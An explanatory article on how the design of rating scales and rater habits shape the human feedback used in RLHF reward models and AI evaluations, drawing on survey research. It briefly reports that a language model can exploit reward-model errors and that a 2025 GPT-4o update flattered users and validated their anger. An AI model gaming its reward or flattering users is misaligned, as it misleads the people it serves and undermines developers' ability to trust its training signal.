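# How Rating Scales Shape the Human Feedback Used to Train and Grade AI Systems

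## What are raters asked, and what happens to their answers?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of their outputs. Developers use it where they cannot write down a rule for what makes an output good. RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes how it has since become one stage in a longer training process. Newer stages rely on automatic checks, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is correct. Human judgment still matters for qualities that these checks cannot settle, like tone and style, and developers also use it to compare finished systems.

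A rater is a person who judges AI outputs. Some raters are paid contractors who work from long written instructions, and others are users who press a button under a chatbot's reply. Developers usually receive a rater's opinion as a mark on a scale. Two people who think equally well of an answer can mark it differently, and one person can mark the same answer differently on two scales. If these differences consistently lean in one direction, they can bias both the systems developers train and the scores they use to compare them.

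### Four questions about two answers

In one of Lambert's examples, a user asks a chatbot how to sleep better. Answer A is a formatted plan with steps for tonight, a list of daily habits and a suggestion to see a clinician if the trouble persists. Answer B is a single sentence recommending a regular bedtime, no late caffeine and a quiet, dark bedroom. Both are reasonable. A developer can ask a rater about them in four ways.

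| Question to the rater | A possible reply | What the developer records |
|---|---|---|
| Is A good or bad? | Thumbs up | 1 (a thumbs-down would be 0) |
| How good is A, from 1 to 5? | 4 | 4 |
| Which is better, A or B? | A | A over B |
| Which is better, and by how much? | A is slightly better | A over B, by one step |

A *rating* is a score that a rater gives to one output on its own. Thumbs up or down is a rating on a two-point scale. A *comparison* is a judgment of which of two outputs is better, and a *graded comparison* also records how much better. Graded comparisons are easy to confuse with ratings because both can appear on screen as a row of numbers, but the number in a graded comparison describes how two outputs compare. In the five-point version that Lambert shows, the middle option is a tie. An early eight-point version had no middle option, so raters had to favor one output.

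Thumbs and plain comparisons require the least thought from raters, so *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026), a study of how to find the best items using a small number of judgments, uses only those two. Ratings can also be cheaper to collect than comparisons, but they lack a reference point. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) explains that a rater who judges one output in isolation has to stay consistent without help, whereas in a comparison the other output serves as the reference, provided that the two are comparable.

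A rating scale with few points also hides differences that raters can see. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), raters scored two answers to the same prompt from 1 to 5, then said which was better and by how much. The two kinds of judgment mostly agreed, but raters still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of the pairs whose helpfulness scores were equal.

How a developer can use these records depends on whether they are ordinal or cardinal. *Ordinal* data give only an order, while *cardinal* data also give meaningful distances, so one improvement can be called five times as large as another. A plain comparison is ordinal. A 1-to-5 rating may also be only ordinal, because nothing ensures that raters mean the same improvement by the step from 3 to 4 as by the step from 4 to 5, even though both steps are 1 point. The same goes for "slightly better" and "much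 better".

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) illustrates the problem with two models and three prompts. One model avoids a critical medical error on the first prompt, and its rival writes slightly better answers to the other two. The rival wins by two prompts to one. If avoiding the error is worth 100 and each small improvement is worth 0.2, the first model is ahead by 100 to 0.4. Whitfill and Slocum propose asking raters how much they would pay for an improvement, because the differences between amounts of money are meaningful. This assumes that every extra dollar matters equally to the rater, and the raters in their study named amounts but did not pay them.

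### From one answer to a trained model

Suppose four raters compare the two sleep answers on the scale that Wang and colleagues used. Raters choose one of three strengths in either direction (1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better", 3 for "much better") and cannot choose a tie. The four ratings are 1, 2, 2 and −2, where positive numbers favour A and negative numbers favour B.

The developer now has to pool these into one number. Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar judgments, averaged them and rounded. Here, 1, 2 and 2 average about 1.67, which rounds to 2, so the dataset would record "A is better" and omit the dissenting rater's judgment. They discarded a pair if its three closest judgments lay more than two points apart, or if the average rounded to zero. Agreement between raters, on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, rose from 0.489 before this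 cleaning to 0.878 after it. Part of that rise occurs because the procedure removes the judgments that disagree. Many datasets have nothing to pool because they typically hold a single comparison for each pair, according to Whitfill and Slocum.

The pooled judgment becomes one training example for a *reward model*. This is a model that learns from human feedback to predict a score for any output, and developers then use its scores to train another model. If the feedback consists of ratings, the reward model can learn to predict the ratings themselves. With comparisons there is no score to copy, because no rater ever gave A one, and the training has to infer scores from who beat whom. The usual tool is the *Bradley-Terry model*, a formula that turns the difference between two outputs' scores into the probability that a rater prefers one of them:

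P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, and exp is the exponential function. Equal scores give A a 0.5 probability of winning. If A scores 2.5 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 2 and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.135), or about 0.88, so A should win about 88 of 100 comparisons. Scores of 102.5 and 100.5 would give the same result, because only the difference enters the formula. A reward-model score on its own therefore can't be used to judge whether an answer is good.

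Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The model learns which features of the text tend to go with winning, perhaps formatting in the case of the sleep answers, and can then score answers that no rater has read. This basic form of training treats "slightly better" and "much better" alike, although some developers also use the strength of the preference.

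The formula also assumes that how often an answer wins measures how much better it is. Whitfill and Slocum object that almost every rater would prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice. The two win rates would be nearly identical, so the formula would assign nearly identical gaps in score. The gaps between reward-model scores therefore measure differences in quality only to the extent that the assumption holds.

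In the last step, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The language model can learn to exploit errors in how the reward model predicts raters' judgments, so developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

Once a reward model is trained, it can score answers without raters. To train InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training method became standard, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). The contractors' judgments on about 33,000 prompts were used to train the reward model, which then scored answers to 31,000 prompts in a dataset with no human labels. Any habits in the contractors' judging could therefore affect the scores of far more answers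 than they read.

Ouyang and colleagues checked whether the reward model had merely learned individual raters' quirks. They split their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by raters in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by raters in the held-out group. Raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The small drop in accuracy is good evidence that the models hadn't just learned the quirks of a few people, but much weaker evidence against a tendency common to the whole pool, because a model trained on some raters would also predict the others well if they all leaned the same way.

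### Grading finished systems

Developers and researchers ask raters the same questions to evaluate finished systems. In Ouyang and colleagues' evaluation, raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to those of its predecessor, GPT-3, in 85% of comparisons (±3 points), a figure called a win rate. Raters also scored overall quality from 1 to 7.

The Bradley-Terry formula can also produce one score for each system instead of one for each answer. In *HEART* (2026), a test of emotional support in conversation, 15 raters used a five-point graded comparison to compare replies by people with replies by 16 language models. The researchers fitted the formula to the results and reported scores in the style of Elo, the rating system for chess players. Other studies keep more of the raw data. The dataset in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) has 25 separate 1-to-5 ratings for each answer to an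 open-ended question, so researchers can study how much people differ as well as their average rating.

Developers sometimes use the same kind of feedback for both training and grading. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT users as an additional training signal. Before the release, OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users, looking at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and the results were positive. But the released model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days.

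OpenAI attributed the failure to a combination of changes and did not isolate the effect of the thumbs data, though it acknowledged that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. The fault probably lay more in what users like than in the two-point scale. Still, a test that uses the same kind of signal as the training is poorly suited to catching a fault in that signal.

### Asymmetry and random error

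Raters misread answers, get tired and press the wrong button. If these errors are independent and fall equally in both directions, averaging more ratings reduces their effect. For example, if an answer deserves a 4 and individual ratings typically miss by about one point, the average of 100 ratings will typically miss by only a tenth of a point. But if every rater also scores half a point too low, adding more raters will bring the average closer to 3.5 instead of 4.

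An *asymmetry* is a directional difference of this second sort, which the scale introduces or carries into the data and which does not reflect the quality of the outputs. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) make the same distinction for comparisons. Independent errors around a stable preference fade as the data grow, while a persistent shift in one direction remains when the data are pooled and may enter the reward model. They hypothesize that stressful working conditions might shift what raters prefer. They have not shown that this happened in the data behind any particular model, but the statistical argument does not depend on the cause of the shift.

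*Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues, 2025) offers some experimental support from a simulation. Language models acted as raters, scoring answers from 0 to 10, and a second system learned to predict their scores. The researchers then corrupted a growing share of the simulated raters. With random noise of 3 points in 30% of the raters, the system still explained more than half of the variation in scores. Shifting raters' scores up or down by as much as 2 points did more damage. Squeezing scores into the range from 2 to 8, which lowers the highest scores and raises the lowest, did the most. At 50% corruption, the explained share fell below 40%. These figures come from different levels of corruption, and simulated raters are not people, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

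Some raters can score more harshly than others. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert aesthetic judgment, the harshest rater gave an average score of 2.30 on a five-point scale and the most lenient gave 3.65. If each of them graded a different AI system, the lenient rater's system would have a 1.35-point advantage unrelated to its quality.

They can also arise between the two ends of a scale. A rater who has already given answer B a 5 out of 5 cannot score answer A any higher, however much better it is, but can still give a worse answer any of four lower scores.

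Finally, rating gaps can arise between groups of outputs or people that raters judge. Suppose raters using a five-point scale give a 5 to useful answers in formal English and a 4 to equally useful answers in casual English. With a thumbs-up/thumbs-down scale, both would get a thumbs-up and the one-point gap would disappear.

However, a lopsided pattern in the data does not establish that raters treat the answers differently. Wang and colleagues found that raters preferred the second answer on the screen in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Raters may favour what they read last, or stronger models may have happened to write more of the second answers, in which case the raters were right. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need either an independent measure of quality or an experiment that changes how they ask the question while keeping the answers the same.

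## How does the design of a scale change the ratings?

Survey researchers have run experiments on scale design for decades. They randomly divide people into groups, ask every group the same question and vary one feature of the scale between groups. Any difference between the groups' answers must come from the scale or from chance. Most of the evidence concerns people's views of their own lives, their universities or public issues, so applying it to ratings of AI outputs requires some extrapolation.

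Some of these experiments measure whether the average rating goes up or down. Others measure *reliability*, or how consistently a scale separates the same items when the same people, or others, rate them again. A scale can be reliable and still raise ratings, because raising every rating by the same amount doesn't change the differences between items.

### The number of points

A scale with more points lets raters record finer differences. Suppose a rater thinks three answers are worth 70, 85 and 95 out of 100. On a thumbs-up/thumbs-down scale, all three get a thumbs-up. On a five-point scale where each point covers 20 marks, they get 4, 5 and 5, and on a ten-point scale they get 7, 9 and 10. The five-point scale shows a *ceiling effect*, where ratings of good outputs crowd at the top and the differences among them are lost. As AI systems improve, more of their answers will get the top rating,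 and a scale that once separated two systems may stop doing so.

Extra points help only if raters can use them consistently. Someone who can't tell an 83 from an 86 may give either number on different days. Researchers disagree about how many points are useful. The usual recommendation was already seven, give or take two, when *Rating Scales* (Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues, 1991) summarised earlier work. Preston and Colman (2000), cited in *The influence of user personality and rating scale features on rating behaviour* (Aniceto, Gena and Vernero, 2023), found that scales with more options were more reliable. But Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) call the findings inconclusive in their review of the survey literature, *Change the Number, Change the Answer*. Some studies found that adding points made answers more consistent, while others found that very fine scales made them less consistent.

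*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that changing a scale's range made almost no difference to the reliability of a group's average score. Twelve graduate students scored the same 150 items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100, and the reliability of their average score was 0.957, 0.941 and 0.953 respectively, where 1 is perfect. However, the students could use fractions on every scale, such as 3.7 out of 5, so the experiment tested the size of the numbers more than the number of available answers. Averaging 12 people's scores also hides a good deal of individual inconsistency.

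The findings above don't settle whether the number of points shifts the average rating. Aniceto and colleagues tested this by having separate groups rate ten pictures on three-, five- or nine-point scales. They reported that the three-point group gave significantly higher ratings than the five-point group, but that result depends on how they converted the scales. They multiplied the three-point ratings by 5/3, which turns the lowest rating into 1.67 instead of 1 and the middle rating into 3.33 instead of 3. The last column below instead converts every scale so that its lowest rating becomes 1 and its highest becomes 5.

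| Scale | Average rating given | Converted by multiplying | Converted by matching the ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 2.0 | 3.33 | 3.0 |
| 5 points | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 9 points | 5.8 | 3.22 | 3.4 |

When the ends of the scales are matched, the three-point scale has the lowest average instead of the highest, and the averages rise with the number of points. That would fit an earlier study, also cited by Aniceto and colleagues, in which people reported greater happiness on scales with more points. The pattern could still be due to chance, since each group had only about 50 people and nobody has tested the corrected figures for significance. A safer conclusion is that a careless conversion formula can create a shift as large as the one researchers are looking for.

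A slider lets a rater answer anywhere along a line instead of choosing from fixed points. Jo and colleagues report that continuous scales preserve more information than fixed categories, but that studies comparing the two have not found either consistently more reliable. The two formats tend to produce different ratings of the same items, so a developer who switches from buttons to a slider halfway through a project may see scores change even if the outputs are no better or worse.

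### Numbers below zero

Changing only the numbers on a scale can shift the average rating. The clearest evidence is a 1988 survey, reported by Schwarz and colleagues, in which 1,032 German adults rated how successful they had been in life. Everyone used a ladder with 11 rungs, from "not at all successful" at the bottom to "extremely successful" at the top, but the rungs were numbered 0 to 10 for one group and −5 to +5 for the other. The middle rung or a lower one was chosen by 34% of people with the 0 to 10 ladder and 13% of those with the −5 to +5 ladder. When both ladders are counted from 0 to 10, the averages were 6.4 and 7.3, respectively.

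The proposed explanation is that people use the numbers to work out what the words mean. "Not at all successful" suggests an absence of success when it appears next to a 0, but failure when it appears next to a −5. Someone whose life has included no great triumphs or disasters might reasonably choose 4 on the scale that starts at 0. On the scale that starts at −5, the same point is labeled −1, which implies a mild failure, so that person would choose a higher point.

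Ratings don't seem to rise on the signed scale mainly because people dislike giving themselves a negative score. Schwarz and colleagues gave an anonymous questionnaire to 101 students, half of whom rated their parents instead of themselves. The signed scale raised the average success rating from 5.96 to 7.38 for the students themselves and from 7.04 to 8.13 for their parents. The effect was about as strong for parents, though it should have been weaker if vanity were the main cause.

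In a third experiment, 22 students read that someone had rated their satisfaction with their health one point above the bottom of a scale, then guessed how many times that person had visited a doctor in the past month. The average guess was 1.0 visits when that point was marked 1 and 2.2 when it was marked −4. The students had no reason to flatter a stranger, so this is good evidence that the numbers changed the meaning of the answer, though the sample was tiny.

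Answers were also more concentrated on the signed ladder. According to the survey's table of answers, 58% of people chose +2 or +3, while 40% chose the same two rungs when they were marked 7 and 8. If raters judged AI outputs the same way, part of the lower half of a signed scale would go nearly unused, and differences among decent outputs would be harder to see.

Later studies found the same shift on shorter scales. *Color, Labels, and Interpretive Heuristics for Response Scales* (Tourangeau, Couper and Conrad, 2007) describes two web experiments on how incidental features such as colour affect answers. Jo and colleagues report that answers moved toward the positive end when the seven points ran from −3 to +3 instead of from 1 to 7. *The Effects of Numerical Labels on Response Scales*, by Sangster, Willits and colleagues, reports 24 experiments that made the same change. In seven of them,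 students or staff rated their university as a place to get an education. The −3 to +3 scale produced more answers above the middle in all seven, and the difference was statistically significant in five.

But a signed scale can also shift answers downward. When Sangster and colleagues asked final-year students how their time to graduation compared with their expectations, 51% said on the signed scale that it was taking longer, compared with 39% on the unsigned one. *Between two minds* (Bottoni and Aizpurua, 2025) reports a similar reversal in a much larger experiment with about 3,300 people in Hungary, Portugal and Great Britain. Participants rated how negative or positive the effects of climate change would be. For the effects on people in the world generally, 82% answered below the middle of the signed scale and 71% below the middle of the unsigned one. The signed scale lowered the average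 on all five questions, though the differences were small.

In both exceptions, most people leaned toward the bad end. Schwarz and colleagues' explanation may still apply. Negative numbers make it obvious which half of the scale means "bad". This deters people with middling opinions from choosing that half, but gives people who expect harm a clear place to record it. If that is right, a signed scale moves people away from the middle and toward the side they already favour. Switching to one would raise the ratings of a mostly good AI system and lower those of a mostly bad one, making the gap between them look wider. These studies did not test that prediction. Bottoni and Aizpurua similarly suggest that people may have used negative numbers to signal how serious they thought climate change was.

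Raters can also interpret negative numbers differently when the quality being rated has no opposite. The sentiment of a film review can be negative, neutral or positive, but toxicity, as Jo and colleagues point out, runs only from none to a great deal. The same is true of harmfulness if the question is how much harm an answer could do. On a harmfulness scale from −5 to +5, one rater might give a harmless answer −5, meaning no harm at all, while another gives it 0, meaning neither harmful nor beneficial. Their ratings would differ by five points even though both think the answer is harmless.

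Schwarz and colleagues recommend numbering a scale from negative to positive when it measures a quality against its opposite, and from zero upward when it measures only how much of the quality is present. It isn't always obvious which kind of scale a quality needs. The low end of a helpfulness scale, for example, could mean an answer that gives no help or one that misleads the user, and a developer has to decide which before choosing the numbers.

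### Midpoints and word labels

A rater might choose the middle of a scale for an average answer, for one with serious strengths and serious faults, or for one that the rater can't assess. Small changes in the numbering also affect how often people choose the middle. In the German survey, 20% of people chose the middle rung when it was marked 5 and 9% when it was marked 0. Renumbering can have such an effect even without negative numbers. Bottoni and Aizpurua describe an experiment in which the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, renumbered a question about political ideology from 0–6 to 1–7. Fewer people chose the middle and more chose the lower end.

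People can also choose zero because they think a question does not apply to them. Sangster and colleagues asked farmers and ranchers in Montana how changes in the cattle industry would affect them. On a question about exports, 15% of the whole sample chose the middle when it was marked 0, compared with 10% when it was marked 4. Once they excluded crop farmers, who had no cattle, the figures were 6% and 7%. The crop farmers had apparently used zero to mean "no effect" rather than an effect halfway between harmful and beneficial.

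Removing the middle option, as Wang and colleagues did for their graded comparisons, recovers weak preferences that a tie would hide, but it also forces raters who have no preference to choose a side. If these raters choose at random, they only add noise. If most of them default to the same choice, such as the last answer they read, the scale biases the ratings toward that choice. A separate "can't tell" button lets raters avoid choosing, but the developer must then decide what to do with the pairs they mark that way.

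The wording of labels can also affect how many people choose the middle of a scale. Sangster and colleagues describe a survey of 2,165 people about how much power a British advertising regulator should have. Changing the label at the low end from "not given any more power" to "given much less power" raised the share of people who chose the middle by about 10 percentage points. Changing the numbers made little difference in that survey.

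Labelling every point on a scale, and not only the ends, seems to protect it from accidental effects of its layout. *Words, Numbers and Visual Heuristics in Web Surveys* (Toepoel and Dillman, 2008) tested this on a Dutch internet panel. The researchers asked 1,541 people about their satisfaction with where they lived, using five answer options, and gave some of them a version with a wider gap before the last option. When only the ends had labels and there were no numbers, the wider gap raised the share choosing the last option on one question from 47.2% to 58.1%. When the researchers added numbers or labelled every point, the gap had no significant effect.

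The published version of the study, *Words, numbers, and visual heuristics in web surveys*, reports that changes to the end points, including the use of negative numbers, also affected answers only on scales that were not fully labelled. This supports an earlier proposal by Tourangeau and colleagues that people rely on words first, then numbers, then features such as colour. However, when Toepoel and Dillman put the options in an illogical order, answers changed even on fully labelled scales.

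Sangster and colleagues also found no significant effect of signed numbers in four experiments where every point had a label. Those experiments asked different questions from the experiments without full labels, which weakens the evidence. Opinions on those four questions were also more evenly divided, which could have hidden a shift toward one end of the scale.

Full labels may improve reliability too, according to earlier research that Schwarz and colleagues cite, though the ratings may still be only ordinal.

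### The other answers in the batch

A rating also depends on what else the rater has seen. The psychologist Allen Parducci described this in the 1960s in his *range-frequency theory*. People stretch a scale over the items in front of them, so the worst item sets the bottom and the best sets the top. They also try to use all parts of the scale about equally often. A rating is a compromise between the two tendencies:

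position on the scale = w × range value + (1 − w) × frequency value

The range value is an item's position between the worst item, at 0, and the best, at 1. The frequency value is the share of the other items that it beats. The weight w is how much the range value counts, and 0.5 is a convenient choice for an example.

Suppose an answer has a true quality of 60 out of 100, and a rater sees it in a batch with answers worth 20, 30, 40 and 70. The batch spans 50 points and the answer is 40 points above the worst one, so its range value is 0.8. It beats three of the four others, so its frequency value is 0.75. The average of the two values is 0.775, which is about 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 5. If the same answer appears in a batch with answers worth 50, 80, 90 and 100, its range value is 0.2, its frequency value is 0.25, and its rating falls to 1.9.

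The frequency value can change a rating even when the range stays the same. If the other answers are worth 20, 65, 68 and 70, the worst and best are the same as in the first batch, but three answers are now worth slightly more than the one worth 60. Its rating therefore drops by a full point, to 3.1.

Real shifts are probably smaller, because raters bring standards from earlier work, and written instructions with examples of each score should help hold those standards steady. But the theory implies that comparing ratings collected at different times is risky. If a developer rates an old system's outputs this year and a much better system's outputs next year, each in its own batch, both could average about 3. Mixing outputs from both systems in every batch makes the averages comparable.

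Comparisons are less exposed to this problem, because the context affects both answers at once and should usually leave their order unchanged. But in a graded comparison, context can still change how much better the rater says one answer is. A rater who has just seen a run of nearly identical pairs may call a modest difference "much better".

### From the question to the trained model

A shift in the ratings matters for training only if it changes the trained model. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, tested this with older technology than today's reward models. They randomly assigned 917 raters to five layouts of a task that asked two yes-or-no questions about each tweet, whether it contained hate speech and whether it contained offensive language. All five layouts used the same 3,000 tweets and the same definitions. One layout put both questions on the same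 screen, and the other four put them on separate screens. Those four varied which question came first and whether raters answered both questions about one tweet before moving to the next or answered one question for all their tweets before starting the other.

Kern and colleagues found that asking raters about hate speech and offensive language separately raised the share of tweets given whichever label came first. With both questions on one screen, raters marked 26.8% of tweets as hate speech and 51.6% as offensive. Raters who answered the hate speech question for all their tweets before starting on offensive language marked 33.5% as hate speech, and those who did the offensive language question first marked 59.0% as offensive. The researchers suggest that fatigue may have lowered the quality of the second round.

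They then trained separate copies of BERT, an early language model, on the data from each layout. When the models classified offensive language in tweets not used in training, the predictions of the four trained on two-screen data agreed with one another at 0.86 to 0.90, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The model trained on one-screen data agreed with them at only 0.68 to 0.75, so the choice of layout had changed how a trained model classified tweets.

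The layout had a modest effect on the models' accuracy. When the models were tested on labels from all five layouts, their balanced accuracy on offensive language ranged from 0.772 to 0.802, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Models also did no better on labels from their own layout than on labels from the others, which counts against the idea that each had learned patterns specific to its layout. The experiment cannot establish which layout produced the right labels, because there is no agreed answer to whether a tweet is offensive.

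It also leaves open whether the layouts changed what raters believed or only how they reported it. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues separated the two in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) by first teaching participants a simple driving game in which each move costs a point, each coin earns one and reaching a marker earns 50. Participants then watched pairs of short clips and chose the path they preferred. Because they had all learned the same point values, the researchers could treat what made a path good as fixed.

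People can still choose in two sensible ways. Suppose one car makes three moves away from the marker and picks up a coin, for a total of −2, while another makes three moves straight toward the marker and gets −3. Someone who adds up the points so far will prefer the first car, while someone who judges the quality of the decisions will prefer the second, because the first car now has further to go. Reward models are normally built on the assumption that people use the first method.

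Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways to move people toward one method or the other. In one experiment, they displayed either the points total or a measure of how far each path fell short of the best possible play, without telling participants to use it. About 40 people saw each version, and their choices moved significantly toward whichever measure they saw. In another, they trained groups of 10 people to calculate one of the measures, and this also moved choices toward the measure each group had learned. When participants then played a new game, only the training in adding up points had a significant effect.

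The third change altered only the question. Each group of nine people answered either "Which path do you prefer?", "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Asking about outcomes produced a small but significant shift toward adding up points, while asking about decision-making had no significant effect. In a version of the game that involved chance, neither of two reworded questions moved choices significantly toward the intended method, and one moved them toward a different method.

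The researchers see this influence as a tool. If a reward model assumes people choose in a certain way, developers can design the interface so that they choose that way. In most of the experiments, data collected this way produced better learned rewards, although training people to add up points made the result worse in the original game. Most of the groups were very small. The effects may also be weaker for chatbots, because a rater who judges a single finished reply has no later moves to consider, so the methods tested here would largely lead to the same choice.

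## How do raters differ in using the same scale?

Two raters who agree about an answer can still score it differently. One might give a 5 to any answer without mistakes, while another saves 5s for exceptional answers. AI datasets often have only a few ratings for each output, so an output's score can depend heavily on who rated it.

### A simple model of a rating

It helps to separate what a rater thinks from how the rater reports it. In a simple model, rater i first forms a felt score for output j:

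felt score = a_i + b_i × u_ij

Here u_ij is the rater's opinion of the output, where 0 means neither good nor bad and higher numbers are better. a_i reflects the rater's *severity* and is lower for harsher raters. b_i is the rater's *spread*, or how far the rater moves along the scale for a given difference in opinion.

The rater then converts the felt score into one of the scale's ratings using personal cut points, of which a five-point scale has four. If the cut points are 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, the rater rounds to the nearest whole number and gives a 5 to anything above 4.5.

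Suppose Maya and Tom have the same opinions of five answers and both use those cut points. Maya is lenient with a wide spread (a = 3.5, b = 1), while Tom is severe with a narrow spread (a = 2.5, b = 0.5).

| Answer | Shared opinion | Maya's felt score | Maya's rating | Tom's felt score | Tom's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.6 | 1.9 | 2 | 1.7 | 2 |
| 2 | −0.6 | 2.9 | 3 | 2.2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 3.7 | 4 | 2.6 | 3 |
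| 4 | 0.8 | 4.3 | 4 | 2.9 | 3 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 5.1 | 5 | 3.3 | 3 |
| Average | | | 3.6 | | 2.6 |

Maya's average is one point higher than Tom's. Subtracting a point from all her ratings would not make them match his, because the two agree on answer 1 and differ by two points on answer 5. Tom also gives each of the last three answers a 3, so a reward model trained on his ratings could not learn that he likes answer 5 best.

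If Maya and Tom compare two answers instead, severity doesn't affect the result. The difference between the felt scores is b_i × (u_A − u_B), so a_i cancels out and both choose the same winner. Spread still affects a graded comparison. Between answers 1 and 5, Maya feels a gap of 3.2 and Tom a gap of 1.6, so she might choose "much better" where he chooses "better".

### Extreme, middle and agreeing answers

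Some people favour certain parts of a scale whatever the question, a habit survey researchers call a *response style*. Someone with an extreme style often chooses the end points. In the model, this person's cut points are bunched around the middle, so even a modest opinion becomes a 1 or a 5. Someone with a midpoint style has a very wide middle category, so only a strong opinion falls outside it.

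Neither style favours high or low scores by itself, but both can produce an asymmetry when the outputs are mostly good or mostly bad. In the table below, Maya's five felt scores represent a mostly good system, and their mirror image represents a mostly bad one. The extreme rater's cut points are 2.4, 2.8, 3.2 and 3.6, and the midpoint rater's are 0.5, 1.6, 4.4 and 5.5.

| Rater | Average for the good system | Average for the bad system | Gap |
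|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds to the nearest number | 3.6 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Extreme style | 3.8 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Midpoint style | 3.2 | 2.8 | 0.4 |

All three raters have the same felt scores, but the gap between the extreme rater's ratings is four times as large as the gap between the midpoint rater's. If a company hired mostly extreme raters for its English tests and mostly midpoint raters for its Japanese tests, its improvements would look larger in English even if they were equal in both languages.

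Raters with an agreeing style tend to agree with whatever statement they are asked to judge. Such a rater might score their agreement with both "This answer is helpful" and "This answer is unhelpful" as 4 out of 5. A merely lenient rater would agree with the first statement and disagree with the second, so asking about both can distinguish the two kinds of rater. A direct question, such as "How helpful is this answer?", reduces the tendency because it contains no statement to agree with.

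In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, fifteen experts in Chinese painting each gave 250 scores from 1 to 5, covering five aspects of 50 paintings. Each expert's average score fell between 2.30 and 3.65. The experts also differed in how often they used the ends of the scale. Scores of 1 or 5 made up 10% of one expert's scores (about 25) and 81% of another's (about 200), with the rest in between.

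These differences remained even though the experts worked from written descriptions of every score. They also studied reference paintings that illustrated the levels before starting, and could reopen them at any time. However, each of the three five-person panels rated a different type of painting. Some of the variation may come from the paintings, although the researchers chose good, medium and poor examples for every panel.

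The experts also disagreed about which paintings were better. If they had differed only in severity and spread, they would have ranked the paintings in the same order, apart from ties. The average rank correlation between two experts' ratings was 0.62, where 1 means an identical order. It rose to 0.74 when the same experts compared pairs of paintings, so comparisons reduced disagreement but didn't remove it. The experts also differed in how often they called ties. Some never did, while one did so for about a quarter of pairs. Those who called more ties tended to agree less with the group's overall order.

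### Can personality or background predict a rater's habits?

If severity followed from personality or nationality, developers could choose a balanced pool of raters in advance. The evidence that it follows from personality is weak. Hu and Pu, cited by Aniceto and colleagues, found that more agreeable and more conscientious people gave more positive ratings. In their own study of picture ratings, Aniceto and colleagues compared people with low and high scores on five personality traits, across four scales and three groupings of the pictures. Only five of the 60 comparisons were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about three.

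One of the five supported the earlier work. On the nine-point scale, conscientious people gave landscapes an average of 7.76, and less conscientious people gave them 6.46. Another was in the opposite direction, with more agreeable people giving abstract pictures lower ratings on a coloured scale. The groups in the significant comparisons had 10 to 22 people each, so neither result is reliable.

Aniceto and colleagues also describe a study by Manjur and colleagues in which a coloured scale raised ratings among extroverts and among people from collectivist cultures, which emphasise the group over the individual. If the finding holds up, a difference between two countries' ratings could depend partly on the scale's colours.

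Larger datasets on harmful language give some reason to doubt that demographic groups differ much in severity. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) analysed four of these datasets in *Who and What?*, using a statistical model that gives each rater a personal baseline, much like a_i. In two of them, one on offensive language and one on hate speech, no rater characteristic had a clear effect on its own.

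Pei and Jurgens had found such effects in an earlier analysis of the offensive language data. Maurer and colleagues suggest that personal baselines may explain the difference. Each of the 262 raters gave about 50 ratings, so a few harsh raters who happened to belong to the same age group would supply hundreds of low or high scores. If the analysis treated every score as independent, those scores could look like strong evidence about the whole group.

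Age did matter when a text contained hateful words, which affected older raters' scores more than younger raters' scores. A single severity number for each rater would miss this difference because it depends on the content being rated. Maurer and colleagues warn that the patterns varied considerably across the four datasets. Their method also pushes small effects toward zero, so it could have missed small differences between groups.

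### Do people see the steps as equal?

A rater's cut points also determine how much improvement each step on the scale represents. Suppose one system receives two 4s and another receives a 3 and a 5. Both average 4, but if raters need twice as much improvement to go from 4 to 5 as from 3 to 4, the second system is better on average.

In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026) asked 1,127 adults in the United States and the United Kingdom to rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. Participants then saw a line with a slider for each number. The sliders for 0 and 10 were fixed at the ends, and the others started in random positions. Participants moved them until the distances between the sliders matched the way they had understood the scale.

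The researchers then calculated how uneven each person's steps were:

unevenness = standard deviation of the gaps / largest possible standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much the gaps between neighbouring numbers vary. It is 0 if all the steps are equal and 1 if a single step covers the whole scale. Among the 883 people who passed the attention and comprehension checks, the average was 0.174. This figure is corrected for people who may have stopped moving the sliders too early, and it treats nearly equal spacing as exactly equal for people who said they had meant the steps to be equal.

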